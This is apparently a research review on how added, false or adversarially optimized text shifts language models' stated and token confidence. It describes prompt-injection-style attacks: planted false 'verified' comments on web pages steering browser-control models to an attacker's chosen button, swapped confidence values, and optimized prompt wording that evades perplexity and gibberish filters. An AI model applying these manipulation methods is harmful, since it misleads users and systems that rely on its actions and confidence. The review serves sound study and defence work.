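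Irrelevant passages and passages on the same topic raised mean confidence, though neither kind helps answer the question. They also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model with irrelevant passages, and by 4.6% and 10.7% with passages on the same topic. Liu and colleagues suggest that the amount of information itself makes models falsely certain. But the models answered each question again every time, so some of the rise may be confidence in new answers. Adding the passages also tripled the number in the prompt, so the comparison with a single passage can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their length.

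Rodionov and colleagues avoided the problem of changed answers by holding the model's reasoning constant, and their results suggest that prompt length alone can raise confidence. They had Qwen3-32B rate reasoning it had written with nothing added to the prompt, and also reasoning it had written with Shakespeare placed before the problem. The model gave the second kind its top confidence class in 41.2% of cases when the Shakespeare was removed for the rating, and in 85.4% when the prompt included 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. An earlier exchange about unrelated problems raised the share less, to 64.4%.

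The model also checked its work less when text was added. When the researchers cut off the end of the reasoning and let the model continue for 64 tokens, it finished reasoning in 21% of cases with nothing added and 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The share of continuations containing "But" fell from 46% to 20%. Higher stated confidence went along with less checking, so the rise may be more than a change in how the model uses the scale. Less checking can lower accuracy when a model has to solve a hard problem from the start. On a set of olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% when Shakespeare came first, and its reasoning was about half as long.

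In the reasoning they inspected, Rodionov and colleagues found only brief remarks dismissing the Shakespeare text as irrelevant. Irrelevant text can evidently affect a model's confidence even when the model recognises it as irrelevant. However, the researchers put the text in front of the problem themselves, and passages that a search engine selects for their similarity to the question may be harder to dismiss.

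Liu and colleagues propose that a model should ignore irrelevant passages and, when passages contradict one another, answer and state its confidence as if it had retrieved nothing. The second rule helps a model that already knows the answer resist a planted falsehood. But it also lets an attacker make the model disregard a true passage by planting a contradictory one, which deprives a model that knows nothing about the topic of its only evidence. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples that follow these rules, in which the model judges each passage before stating its confidence, lowered average ECE from about 0.41 to 0.30.

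### Uncertainty as a set of possible answers

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, measured uncertainty through the probabilities of answer options. They tested eight RAG methods on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, covering health claims, code, mathematics, science and news, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. Their measure comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. In its simplest form, the set for a question $x$ is

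$$S(x)=\{c : 1-p_c(x)\le \hat q\}$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability of option $c$. The cut-off $\hat q$ comes from separate questions with known answers. It is roughly the value that $1-p$ for the right answer stays below on 90% of them.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.85, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. If a model gives four options 0.70, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04, the set has two members. If it gives them 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, the set has three. Nguyen and colleagues average the set size from this rule with the size from a rule that adds options in order of probability. Larger sets mean greater uncertainty, but not always more even probabilities. If a model often gives wrong answers high probabilities on the questions used to find $\hat q$, the minimum probability must be lower to keep the right answers in, and the sets grow.

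In one test, the researchers added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each method normally retrieved. Naive RAG, the simplest method, searches once and pastes the results into the prompt. Its accuracy at matching code changes to their descriptions fell from 0.76 to 0.22, and its average set grew from 2.46 options to 4.47. On a set of fact-checking questions, its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.47 and its average set grew from 2.05 options to 2.36. On simple coding questions, which the model answered well without any documents, almost nothing changed.

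These option probabilities moved towards greater uncertainty, while stated confidence in the *NOVA* experiments rose with irrelevant passages. The contrast is suggestive because both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but the questions differed and Liu and colleagues always kept the correct passage in the prompt. In both tests where irrelevant documents did harm, naive RAG's accuracy dropped to almost exactly what the model scored without retrieval. The extra documents may have distracted the model, or they may have pushed useful ones out of the prompt, since at least one of the methods cuts its retrieved text at 4,000 tokens.

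### Showing a model altered confidence values

Another pair of tests in *URAG* comes closer to manipulating confidence directly. In the self-aware condition, the prompt lists the probability that the model gave each option on a first pass and describes these as the confidence of its previous answer. The wrong-aware condition uses the same prompt but swaps the highest value with a lower one. The documents, question and options stay the same. These are averages over the eight sets of questions:

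| Method | Accuracy, no values | Accuracy, true values | Accuracy, swapped values | Set size, no values | Set size, true values | Set size, swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 2.42 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Self-RAG | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 2.51 | 2.89 | 2.60 |
| RAT | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.79 | 3.08 | 2.98 |
| REPLUG | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.28 |
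| FiD | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 3.61 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare the prompt with swapped values to the ordinary prompt and conclude that misleading confidence cues lower accuracy and raise uncertainty. The prompt with true values is a better baseline because it differs from the swapped prompt only in the numbers. Against that baseline, swapping lowered naive RAG's accuracy by about four percentage points but made its sets smaller, which indicates less uncertainty. So most of the added uncertainty came from showing the model any confidence values, whether true or false.

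The accuracy of RAT, which revises step-by-step reasoning with newly retrieved text, fell 11 points when it was given true values and almost no further when those values were swapped. The drop seems to have come from the presence of the numbers, regardless of whether they were correct.

REPLUG was the most stable method with true values, which barely changed its accuracy or set size, but swapped values lowered its accuracy on six of the eight question sets, by about as much as they did for naive RAG. FiD's results hardly changed in either condition, but it uses a smaller model and was right only 31% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose. Of the methods that answered reasonably well, Self-RAG, which decides whether to retrieve and scores several candidate answers, lost the least accuracy when the values were swapped.

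REPLUG's design might help more against a planted document. It runs the model once for each retrieved document $d$ and averages the results:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{d}\lambda_d\,p(y\mid d,x)$$

The weight $\lambda_d$ depends on how similar the document is to the question. In these tests, the altered values were in the instructions, which every run shares, so averaging couldn't reduce their effect. A single planted document would affect only its own run. If the similarity scores lie between 0 and 1, REPLUG's formula gives one document among ten at most 23% of the total weight, but *URAG* did not test this.

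Nguyen and colleagues describe the swapped values as a form of prompt injection that targets what the model takes its own beliefs to be. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the values don't come from a document and don't instruct the model to report anything. They also apply to particular options, so they point towards an answer. The models could change that answer, but they never stated a confidence.

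### A false comment on a web page

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the added text where an outsider could write it. They tested four commercial decision models: TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13 and 1.14, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. These models choose from a list of actions and return a probability for each, without writing out their reasoning. They are built for speed, and one use is controlling web browsers.

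The researchers made 1,440 artificial web pages, each with some numbers, a comment from an outside requester and two to four buttons. The task might be to click the button showing the sum of two numbers. Each page had three versions that differed only in the comment, and the correct answer was the same in all three. The comment was neutral, contained a wrong result, or gave a number or symbol a wrong meaning that led to a wrong result. The false claims were also labeled as verified, so the effect of the false comments includes that of an authority cue.

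Confidence here is the highest probability the model returned. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, wrong result | Accuracy, wrong meaning | Confidence, neutral | Confidence, wrong result | Confidence, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95 | 37 | 37 | 93 | 83 | 76 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96 | 80 | 27 | 95 | 86 | 80 |
| Luna Decisions | 79 | 34 | 45 | 77 | 79 | 55 |
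| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94 | 43 | 40 | 90 | 89 | 79 |

At least one of the two false comments led the model to the attacker's chosen button on 75% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model. The comment giving a wrong result worked better on hard calculations, where the model was less able to work out the answer itself. The comment giving a wrong meaning worked better on easy calculations, where the model could calculate correctly from the false premise.

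Mean confidence changed much less than accuracy. For Microsoft Decision-1, a comment with a wrong result cut accuracy by 51 percentage points and confidence by one. For Luna Decisions, the same kind of comment cut accuracy by 45 points and raised confidence by three. These averages include confidence in wrong actions caused by the comment, so they don't show how confidence changed when the action stayed the same.

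False comments usually lowered a model's confidence in the right action even when it still chose that action. Jev 1.13 chose correctly on both the neutral page and the page with a wrong result in the comment on 527 tasks, and the probability it gave the right action fell on 509 of them. Across the four models and both kinds of comment, that probability fell in 81% to 97% of such cases. Li and colleagues don't report the average size of the fall, and these are probably the cases in which the comment had the least effect. A small reduction could be reasonable if outside comments are sometimes right, but it is harder to defend when the model can read the numbers on the page and calculate the answer itself.

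Confidence in the wrong actions was often high. Of the 838 tasks on which a wrong result turned Jev 1.13 from a right action to a wrong one, it gave the wrong action a probability of at least 0.8 on 631. A program that filters on confidence would therefore let most of these errors through, and a stricter filter made the remaining decisions worse:

| Comment | Accepted at 0.80 or above | Wrong | Accepted at 0.95 or above | Wrong |
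|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,251 | 0.7% | 1,091 | 0.2% |
| Wrong result | 924 | 75.3% | 484 | 95.9% |
| Wrong meaning | 700 | 83.7% | 350 | 90.6% |

On neutral pages, high confidence was an excellent sign that Jev 1.13 was right, but on pages with a false comment, it was a sign that the model had accepted the claim. A confidence threshold that is safe on trusted pages can therefore be harmful on others, and a program can't distinguish the two kinds of page by the score alone.

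Telling the models to ignore all outside information helped most of them considerably. For Jev 1.13, the average success rate of the two attacks fell from 62% to 10%, and ECE with a wrong result fell from 0.47 to 0.04. But a model can't follow that rule if its task is to summarise the comments. A milder instruction to weigh outside information against the records made comments with a wrong meaning more successful against three of the four models.

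Reasoning also improved accuracy. On 48 of the tasks, Luna Decisions was right on 29% of the altered pages. The ordinary chat version of the same base model was right on 54% without reasoning and 83% with about 30 tokens of reasoning, so part of the gain came from the change of interface. Li and colleagues compared only accuracy and response time in this test, so it doesn't show whether reasoning also makes the model's confidence less susceptible to the altered pages.

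### Claims that a model can't check

The web pages contained everything needed to refute the comment. *The Civilization Framework* tests what happens when a model has limited means of checking a claim, and asks the model to state its confidence. Claude Opus 5 answered 53 factual questions that it couldn't reliably answer from memory, using either a web search limited to three calls or a fuller set of tools for searching, opening pages and running code. In some trials, the prompt first gave it another AI agent's conclusion.

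| Tools | Other agent's claim | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | None | 32.5% | 45.5 |
| Search only | False | 34.0% | 69.2 |
| Search only | Correct | 99.5% | 77.2 |
| Full | None | 97.6% | 91.3 |
| Full | False | 95.3% | 90.9 |

When the model had only search, a false claim raised its confidence by nearly 24 points and its accuracy by 1.5. A correct claim raised confidence by only eight points more than a false one, though it made the model right almost every time. The model seems to have become more confident mainly because it was given an answer, whether or not the answer was true. With full tools, the false claim did not change the model's confidence.

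The rise from 45.5 to 69.2 includes the 54.2% of trials in which the model adopted the false claim, so it doesn't measure confidence in unchanged answers. When the model kept its answer, its confidence rose 10.6 points in the search-only trials described earlier, where it committed to an answer before it saw the claim. Of those 128 unchanged answers, 63 were wrong. With full tools, confidence in unchanged answers rose only 3.2 points (205 trials).

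Surprisingly, confidence rose in these trials even though the claim contradicted the answer the model kept. The model may have searched again and found support for its answer, or rejecting a rival answer may have increased its confidence in its own. There was no neutral second message, so the effect of the claim can't be separated from that of answering twice. Part of the gap between the two groups probably comes from the scale, because confidence with full tools was already above 90 and had little room to rise. The counts also compare answers only by broad category (correct, adopted or other), so some changes from one wrong answer to another may have been recorded as unchanged.

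All of these results are exploratory because the model exceeded its limit on tool calls too often, which counts as a failed check under the experiment's preregistration. The claim also came from the prompt, not from a page the model had retrieved.

### Orders about confidence in a document

No experiment in this section held the answer fixed and planted an instruction in a retrieved document to report a particular confidence. Rodionov and colleagues held the reasoning fixed, but the text they added contained no instructions. Liu and colleagues put text in the retrieved passages and asked for stated confidence, but the passages contained only facts, true or false. Li and colleagues planted text on a page, but it concerned the answer, and they measured returned probabilities. The experiments show that outside text can change confidence, sometimes without changing the answer, but they don't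 show whether a model would follow a planted instruction about what confidence to report.

Two findings suggest that some models would. Instructions in a system prompt can strongly shift stated confidence, as the very cautious prompt did for GPT-3.5, and the decision models in *Too Fast to Doubt?* often acted on text from an outsider. But those models accepted false claims, which is different from following instructions. Developers also train models to prioritise the operator's instructions over the text of a page, and models may recognise an explicit instruction about confidence as an attack more easily than a plausible falsehood. Such an instruction could even lower confidence if it leads the model to distrust the whole document.

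The effect of a planted instruction on stated confidence probably also depends on when the system asks for the confidence. If the model states it in the same reply as the answer, the instruction is still in the prompt. If the system asks later and shows the model only the question and its answer, the instruction is gone, though it may already have influenced the answer. Asking later in this way also removes the genuine evidence in the documents, so the confidence scores may be less informed.

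A direct test could fix the answer and compare the model's stated confidence when the same retrieved document contains an order to report high confidence, an order to report low confidence, or a neutral sentence of the same length. If confidence rose with one order and fell with the other, the length of the added text couldn't explain the difference. Putting the same orders in the system prompt would show how much their source matters. Measuring the token confidence of the answer in each case would show whether the order changed more than the reported number.

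The studies also provide little evidence about systems in use. Liu and colleagues searched the real Wikipedia, but with small research models and no attacker. Li and colleagues tested commercial models, but on artificial pages, and scored each click before it was executed. The studies don't show how often people plant text to change a deployed model's confidence, or how often those attempts would get past a product's other safeguards.

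## Automated searches for wording that lowers confidence

The tests so far used wording that researchers wrote in advance. In work presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Obadinma and Zhu used programs to search for wording that lowers stated confidence. Each program makes a small change to a prompt, asks the model again for its answer and confidence, and keeps the change if the stated confidence drops. The programs need only the model's replies, so they also work on commercial models whose token probabilities are not available.

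Four of the searches altered existing text, which could be the user's question, the system prompt that explains how to report confidence, or a worked example of a reply. One replaced words with synonyms, one mixed synonyms with misspellings, one introduced only typing errors, and one replaced, swapped or deleted words at random. To preserve the meaning, all four rejected any version that scored below 0.8 on an automated measure of similarity to the original. Two more searches added text to the system prompt to find wording that would lower confidence on many questions at once.

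The main targets were Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Each search of the question text used 200 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and StrategyQA. The researchers asked for confidence in four ways:

- plain: an answer and a percentage, with no reasoning;
- step-by-step: reasoning first, then an answer and a percentage;
- scored steps: a percentage for every step of the reasoning, combined with the final one by a geometric mean;
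- three samples: three step-by-step replies, with their percentages averaged.

### Results by elicitation method

These are the average drops in confidence, in points out of 100, when the searches altered the question. Each row except the last covers both models and all three question sets.

| Elicitation | Confidence before | Drop, synonyms | Questions with a drop | Drop, random word changes | Questions with a drop |
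|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.8 | 3.5 | 10% | 5.3 | 19% |
| Step-by-step | 91.7 | 2.0 | 12% | 4.3 | 27% |
| Scored steps | 70.0 | 11.7 | 53% | 13.4 | 61% |
| Three samples | 91.4 | 5.9 | 43% | 7.6 | 59% |
| All | 84.2 | 5.8 | 29.3% | 7.6 | 41.5% |

Obadinma and Zhu give the last percentage as 42.5%, but one row of their results appears to have its values in the wrong columns, and correcting it gives 41.5%.

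Individual results varied widely around the averages. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-3.5's mean confidence from 94.7 to 94.4 on TruthfulQA with the plain prompt, but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 89.9 to 74.3 on StrategyQA with three samples.

A mean drop of 5.8 points doesn't mean that a typical question lost 5.8 points, because on most questions the synonym search found nothing that worked. If $s$ is the share of questions on which confidence fell and $\bar d_{\text{success}}$ is the average drop on those questions, then

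$$\bar d_{\text{all}} = s\cdot\bar d_{\text{success}}$$

In the GPT-3.5 example, confidence fell on 3.5% of questions by an average of 7.9 points, or 0.3 points averaged over all questions. In the Llama example, it fell on 74% of questions by an average of 21.0 points, or about 15.5 points over all questions. Across all settings, successful attacks lowered confidence by an average of 18.5 points with synonyms and 17.6 with random word changes. These last two averages include only successful attacks, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

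Most of the drop for the plain prompt comes from one odd setting, Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA. The model's mean confidence there was only 43.2 before any attack, although the questions have two possible answers and a model that is less than 50% sure of one should choose the other. Without that setting, the plain prompt's average drop is 0.9 points for synonyms and 2.3 for random word changes.

Scored steps lost the most points, perhaps because a lower score on any step pulls down the geometric mean. A finer score also registers small changes that are lost when a model keeps repeating a number such as 95. But the starting level also matters, because in log-odds the fall from 70.0 to 58.3 with synonyms is 0.51, slightly less than the 0.58 for three samples, which started at 91.4.

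Random word changes lowered confidence by 11.2 points in the system prompt, 9.0 in the worked example and 4.8 in the question. The researchers tested this with only the plain and step-by-step prompts. The system prompt explains what the percentage means, so altering it may change how the model uses the scale.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Random word changes to the question lowered confidence by 4.7 points in Llama 3 70B and 10.2 in the 8B model, but by 6.6 points in GPT-4o and only 5.1 in GPT-3.5.

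### Drops on unchanged answers

These averages don't meet the condition that the answer stays the same. The synonym search changed 22.2% of the initially correct answers and 34.9% of the initially wrong ones, while random word changes altered 42.0% and 74.0%, respectively. Each search stopped as soon as the answer changed and recorded the confidence in the new answer, so the averages have the selection problem described earlier.

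The percentages for correct answers are also unreliable because they weight every setting equally. For Llama 3 8B with step-by-step reasoning on TruthfulQA, the reported percentages imply that only 7 of the 200 initial answers were correct, so one changed answer shifts that setting's result by 14 percentage points. The researchers' program also recorded replies it couldn't read as "none of the above" with a confidence no better than chance, so a formatting failure could count as both a changed answer and a large drop in confidence.

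In the search I consider most informative, Obadinma and Zhu repeated the random word changes but rejected any that altered the answer. Mean confidence still fell by 9.2 points for Llama 3 8B, compared with 10.2 when the answer could change, and by 5.0 points for GPT-3.5, compared with 5.1. Confidence again fell most with scored steps (13.9 points) and least with step-by-step prompts (2.7). Most of the average drop therefore didn't depend on changed answers.

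A different analysis, which used only the answers that stayed the same in the original searches, seems to point the other way. For Llama 3 8B with the plain prompt on TruthfulQA, the researchers compare a drop of 0.2 points on those answers with 19.3 points overall. But 19.3 is the average over successful attacks, while 0.2 is so small that it must include questions where confidence never fell. The better comparison is with the average over all questions, which was 1.4. The original searches also stopped when an answer changed, so, unlike the repeated search, they never looked for wording that would lower confidence in the old answer.

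These drops count as steering only if the altered questions kept their meaning. A model should be less sure of its answer to a garbled question. An automated similarity score can stay high even when a search deletes "not" or replaces a medical term with a near-synonym, and the study doesn't separate such cases from harmless rewording.

Token confidence sometimes moved differently from stated confidence. For Llama 3 8B with the plain prompt on StrategyQA, typing errors lowered mean stated confidence from 43.2 to 20.3 while mean token confidence rose from 92.3 to 95.7. On the other two question sets, both usually fell. These averages include cases where the model's answer changed, so they don't show how far the two measures diverge when the answer stays the same.

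### Text added to the system prompt

Two of the searches added text. One looked for a list of confidence-related words that was more effective at lowering confidence, and the other refined sentences written to encourage low confidence indirectly. Random, unoptimized words related to confidence are a useful control for both.

| Added text | Drop, Llama 3 8B | Drop, GPT-3.5 | Correct answers changed, Llama 3 8B | Correct answers changed, GPT-3.5 |
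|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 0.8 | 45.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimized words | 10.3 | 1.6 | 55.9% | 6.9% |
| Optimized sentence | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.2% | 6.5% |

Random words changed many of Llama's answers but barely changed its mean confidence, so the search accounts for most of the drop in confidence but few of the changed answers. The study's introduction reports drops of up to 30% in average confidence. The largest was a 29.5-point drop for Llama, when the optimized words were used on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, but those words also changed all of its initially correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones.

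The optimized sentence is closer to confidence steering, since it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 6.7 points while changing few correct answers. It also resembles a disguised instruction to be cautious. Openly asking for a low score had a much larger effect. When the same researchers put that request after the question, both models' confidence fell by more than 60 points with the plain prompt.

### Worst cases and ordinary prompts

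A search measures something different from a model's everyday sensitivity to wording. Let $c(x)$ be the stated confidence for prompt $x$, $N(x)$ the set of permitted rewordings, and $Q$ the distribution of rewordings that real users produce. Then

$$d_{\text{worst}}(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\bigl[c(x)-c(x')\bigr],\qquad d_{\text{typical}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\bigl[c(x)-c(x')\bigr]$$

A successful search proves that at least one rewording lowers the model's stated confidence. The drop it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, because a better search might find a larger one. The search doesn't show how common such rewordings are.

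Suppose harmless rewordings move confidence up or down at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single rewording then has no effect on average, but the lowest of ten scores averages about 7.7 points below the original. A search that keeps only drops could therefore find a large effect even for a model whose average confidence is stable under ordinary rewording.

Repeating an identical prompt can also produce a lower confidence rating if the replies vary. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude's repeated ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 0.127 on GPQA. With the larger figure, the lowest of ten ratings from an unchanged prompt would be about 0.20 below the mean. In the study by Obadinma and Zhu, this mainly concerns the three-sample method, because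 the other methods used settings that minimize random variation. Repeating the unchanged prompt as many times as the search tried new wording, as a control, would show how much of the drop was noise.

Wording that nobody optimized to lower confidence seems to have much smaller average effects. Obadinma and Zhu tested film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause wrong classifications. Mean confidence fell by at most 5 points, although GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 100% to about 86%. When they deleted words from questions, starting with the most influential, mean confidence stayed within 15 points of the original even with most of the text gone. That stability is a fault, because a model should be less confident when most of the question is missing. Xia and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt that elicits the answer barely changed confidence in equivalent answers.

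The worst case still matters if someone has a reason to look for it, especially in a system prompt, where one successful change affects every later question. The attacks described here only lower confidence, and the researchers expect attacks that raise it to have less effect because these models already give scores near the top of the scale.

### Defences

The researchers tried several defences against the optimized sentence, and none worked well. A filter for improbable text, set to let all clean prompts through, caught fewer than half of the harmful ones in eight of nine settings for Llama 3 8B, though it caught at least 86% of the less natural word lists. A gibberish detector caught none in five of the nine settings. Having another model paraphrase the prompt, or averaging over copies with random character changes, often altered confidence even on clean prompts. On MedMCQA with the plain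 prompt, the optimized sentence lowered Llama's confidence by 0.9 points on its own and by 34.5 points when the prompt was then paraphrased.

### Tests on newer models

These results cover older models, since GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024. Several studies from 2026 use related methods on other targets. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) altered harmless questions with techniques that people use to bypass safety training. They tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. They wanted to improve this measure, not to attack stated confidence, and their best variant cut ECE by an average of 15.8% compared with repeating the original question. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent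 Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches for rewordings that preserve a question's meaning, but scores whether the answers remain faithful.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an attack can change stated confidence without changing the answer. Its attack makes small changes to images that leave a model's answer exactly the same but make confidence read from inside the model misleading. The attacker needs access to the model's internals and must compute a new change for each item, and the changes don't transfer to other models. Like the searches for wording, the attack shows that confidence can be changed separately from the answer, but it affects internal rather than stated confidence.

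## Measurements of stated and token confidence on the same answers

Steering that raises stated confidence would be easier to detect if token confidence stayed the same and was a reliable baseline. Researchers have disagreed about how reliable token confidence is, even on ordinary prompts.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chat models fine-tuned with human feedback: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Many such models didn't expose their token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and estimated the model's probability from the share that gave the most common one. They compared this estimate with the probability the model stated beside its best guess. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4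 on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the sampling estimate.

The result for ranking was much closer. The researchers also measured average accuracy as a system answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Stated confidence did better on this measure in 8 of the 15 combinations.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion. The models they tested answered factual questions and labelled each answer "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers applied a cut-off to the token probabilities to produce the same two labels, then counted how often each kind of label matched whether the answer was correct. The last column below gives the score for saying "uncertain" every time, which equals the model's error rate.

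| Questions and model | Stated | Token | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries, Llama 2 7B | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| Google queries, Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| Google queries, GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51.8% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
| Google queries, ChatGPT | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |
| Naming a celebrity's parent, GPT-3.5 Instruct | 64.2% | 68.5% | 45.3% |
| Naming a celebrity's parent, ChatGPT | 62.0% | 76.7% | 42.2% |
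| Naming that parent's child, GPT-3.5 Instruct | 72.4% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Naming that parent's child, ChatGPT | 68.0% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

For both models tested on questions that ask for the child, which are less common in training text, token confidence beat stated confidence by more than it did on questions about parents. But the researchers set the cut-off for token confidence to the value that worked best on other questions from the same set, and made no such adjustment for stated confidence. When a model is wrong about 85% of the time, a fitted cut-off can score well by marking nearly every answer uncertain. ChatGPT's cut-off marked 93% of its answers about children uncertain and scored only 1.4 points higher than giving every answer the same verdict. The questions about parents are better evidence for token confidence, because it beat that baseline by 23 and 35 points on them.

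Later comparisons mostly favour token probabilities, with reservations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised the ECE of the option probabilities by an average of 0.131. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, raised it by another 0.027. This helps explain why Tian and colleagues found poor probabilities in tuned models. Even so, the tuned models' option probabilities had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.42 in chat format, compared with 0.41 to 0.71 for their stated percentages. The comparison gives the option probabilities an advantage because they must sum to one, whereas the researchers asked for a percentage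 for each option separately, so a model could state high confidence in several incompatible answers.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) also reports lower errors for token-based scores, but finds that every type of score it tested was poorly calibrated. In *I-CALM*, Llama 3 8B's token probabilities were better calibrated than its stated confidence. The two commercial models in the comparison didn't provide token probabilities.

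### One answer in three scoring contexts

The early studies differed in their models, questions, measures and prompts, so they can't show which difference produced the disagreement. Kim and Kang removed most of these differences by fixing the answers. Each model gave a guess and a probability in one reply, using the prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration*. The researchers kept the answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong, and read the token confidence of that same answer in three contexts:

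- in the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the answer opens the model's reply;
- in the Answer slot, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply opens with "Answer:";
- in the Guess slot, the user's message is the full request for a guess and a probability, and the reply opens with "Guess:", which is where the model originally wrote the answer.

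They did this for five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which makes 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 answers each. For a metric $M$ such as ECE or AUROC and a context $X$, the gap between the two kinds of confidence is

$$g_X^M=M(c_{\text{verb}},y)-M(c_{\text{tok}}^X,y)$$

where $y$ holds the labels. A lower ECE is better, so a positive ECE gap favours token confidence. A positive AUROC gap favours stated confidence. These are the averages over the 20 settings:

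| Score | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated | 0.81 (wrong answers), 0.91 (right answers) | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated and token confidence differ by roughly 0.7 on average in the bare context and by roughly 0.1 in the Guess slot, although the answers and stated confidences are the same in both.

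The two contexts have almost the same average ECE, but token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the Guess slot. Token confidence was better calibrated in the Guess slot in 8 of the 10 settings where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of the settings where it got fewer than half right. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but the ECE gap within a setting moved by a mean of 0.287 in one direction or the other, compared with an average gap size of 0.304 in the bare context.

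Rescaling can't explain the change in AUROC, because it doesn't affect AUROC. Token confidence ranked the answers better in the Guess slot than in the bare context in all 20 settings, so the context changed which answers had the higher scores. On average, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.134 higher than that of token confidence in the bare context and 0.055 lower in the Guess slot. The better measure switched between contexts in 8 settings under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only settings where the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in both contexts. The shifts were at least as large in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

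Published comparisons rarely share a scoring context. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies and found that nine took the probability-based score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, while six took it from a prompt that did. For four of the 15, Kim and Kang had to infer the context because the paper didn't fully state it.

### Which part of the prompt changes token confidence

Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out what caused the shift. They scored the same answers after four versions of the user's message and began the reply with either "Answer:" or "Guess:".

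| User's message | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean confidence, "Answer:" | Mean confidence, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

The request for a short guess had by far the largest effect, probably because it changes the expected form of the reply. After a plain question, a chat model may be more likely to open with a full sentence, so the probability of a bare name or date partly reflects how unusual that form of reply would be. When the prompt asks for a short guess, the probability mostly reflects how likely that answer is compared with other answers.

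When the reply opened with "Guess:", asking for a probability barely changed the ranking but raised mean token confidence from 0.663 to 0.732. The answer stayed fixed and the request contained no evidence about it, so token confidence can shift without new evidence, as stated confidence does under steering. The size of each effect depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. When the reply opened with "Answer:", the same request barely changed mean confidence and lowered AUROC by 0.033.

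Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of request in multiple-choice tasks and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Removing the request for confidence raised the base models' average token confidence from 0.569 to 0.617 with one prompt and from 0.596 to 0.617 with another. Token confidence did not change significantly in instruction-tuned models, and accuracy stayed the same in every case.

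An answer also has higher token confidence in the context that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using only the request for a short guess. In the bare context, the two sets had nearly equal token confidence (0.149 and 0.157). In the Guess slot, the answers the models had written there scored 0.732, while the second set scored 0.545. Some advantage is expected because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which favors answers that are probable in their own context.

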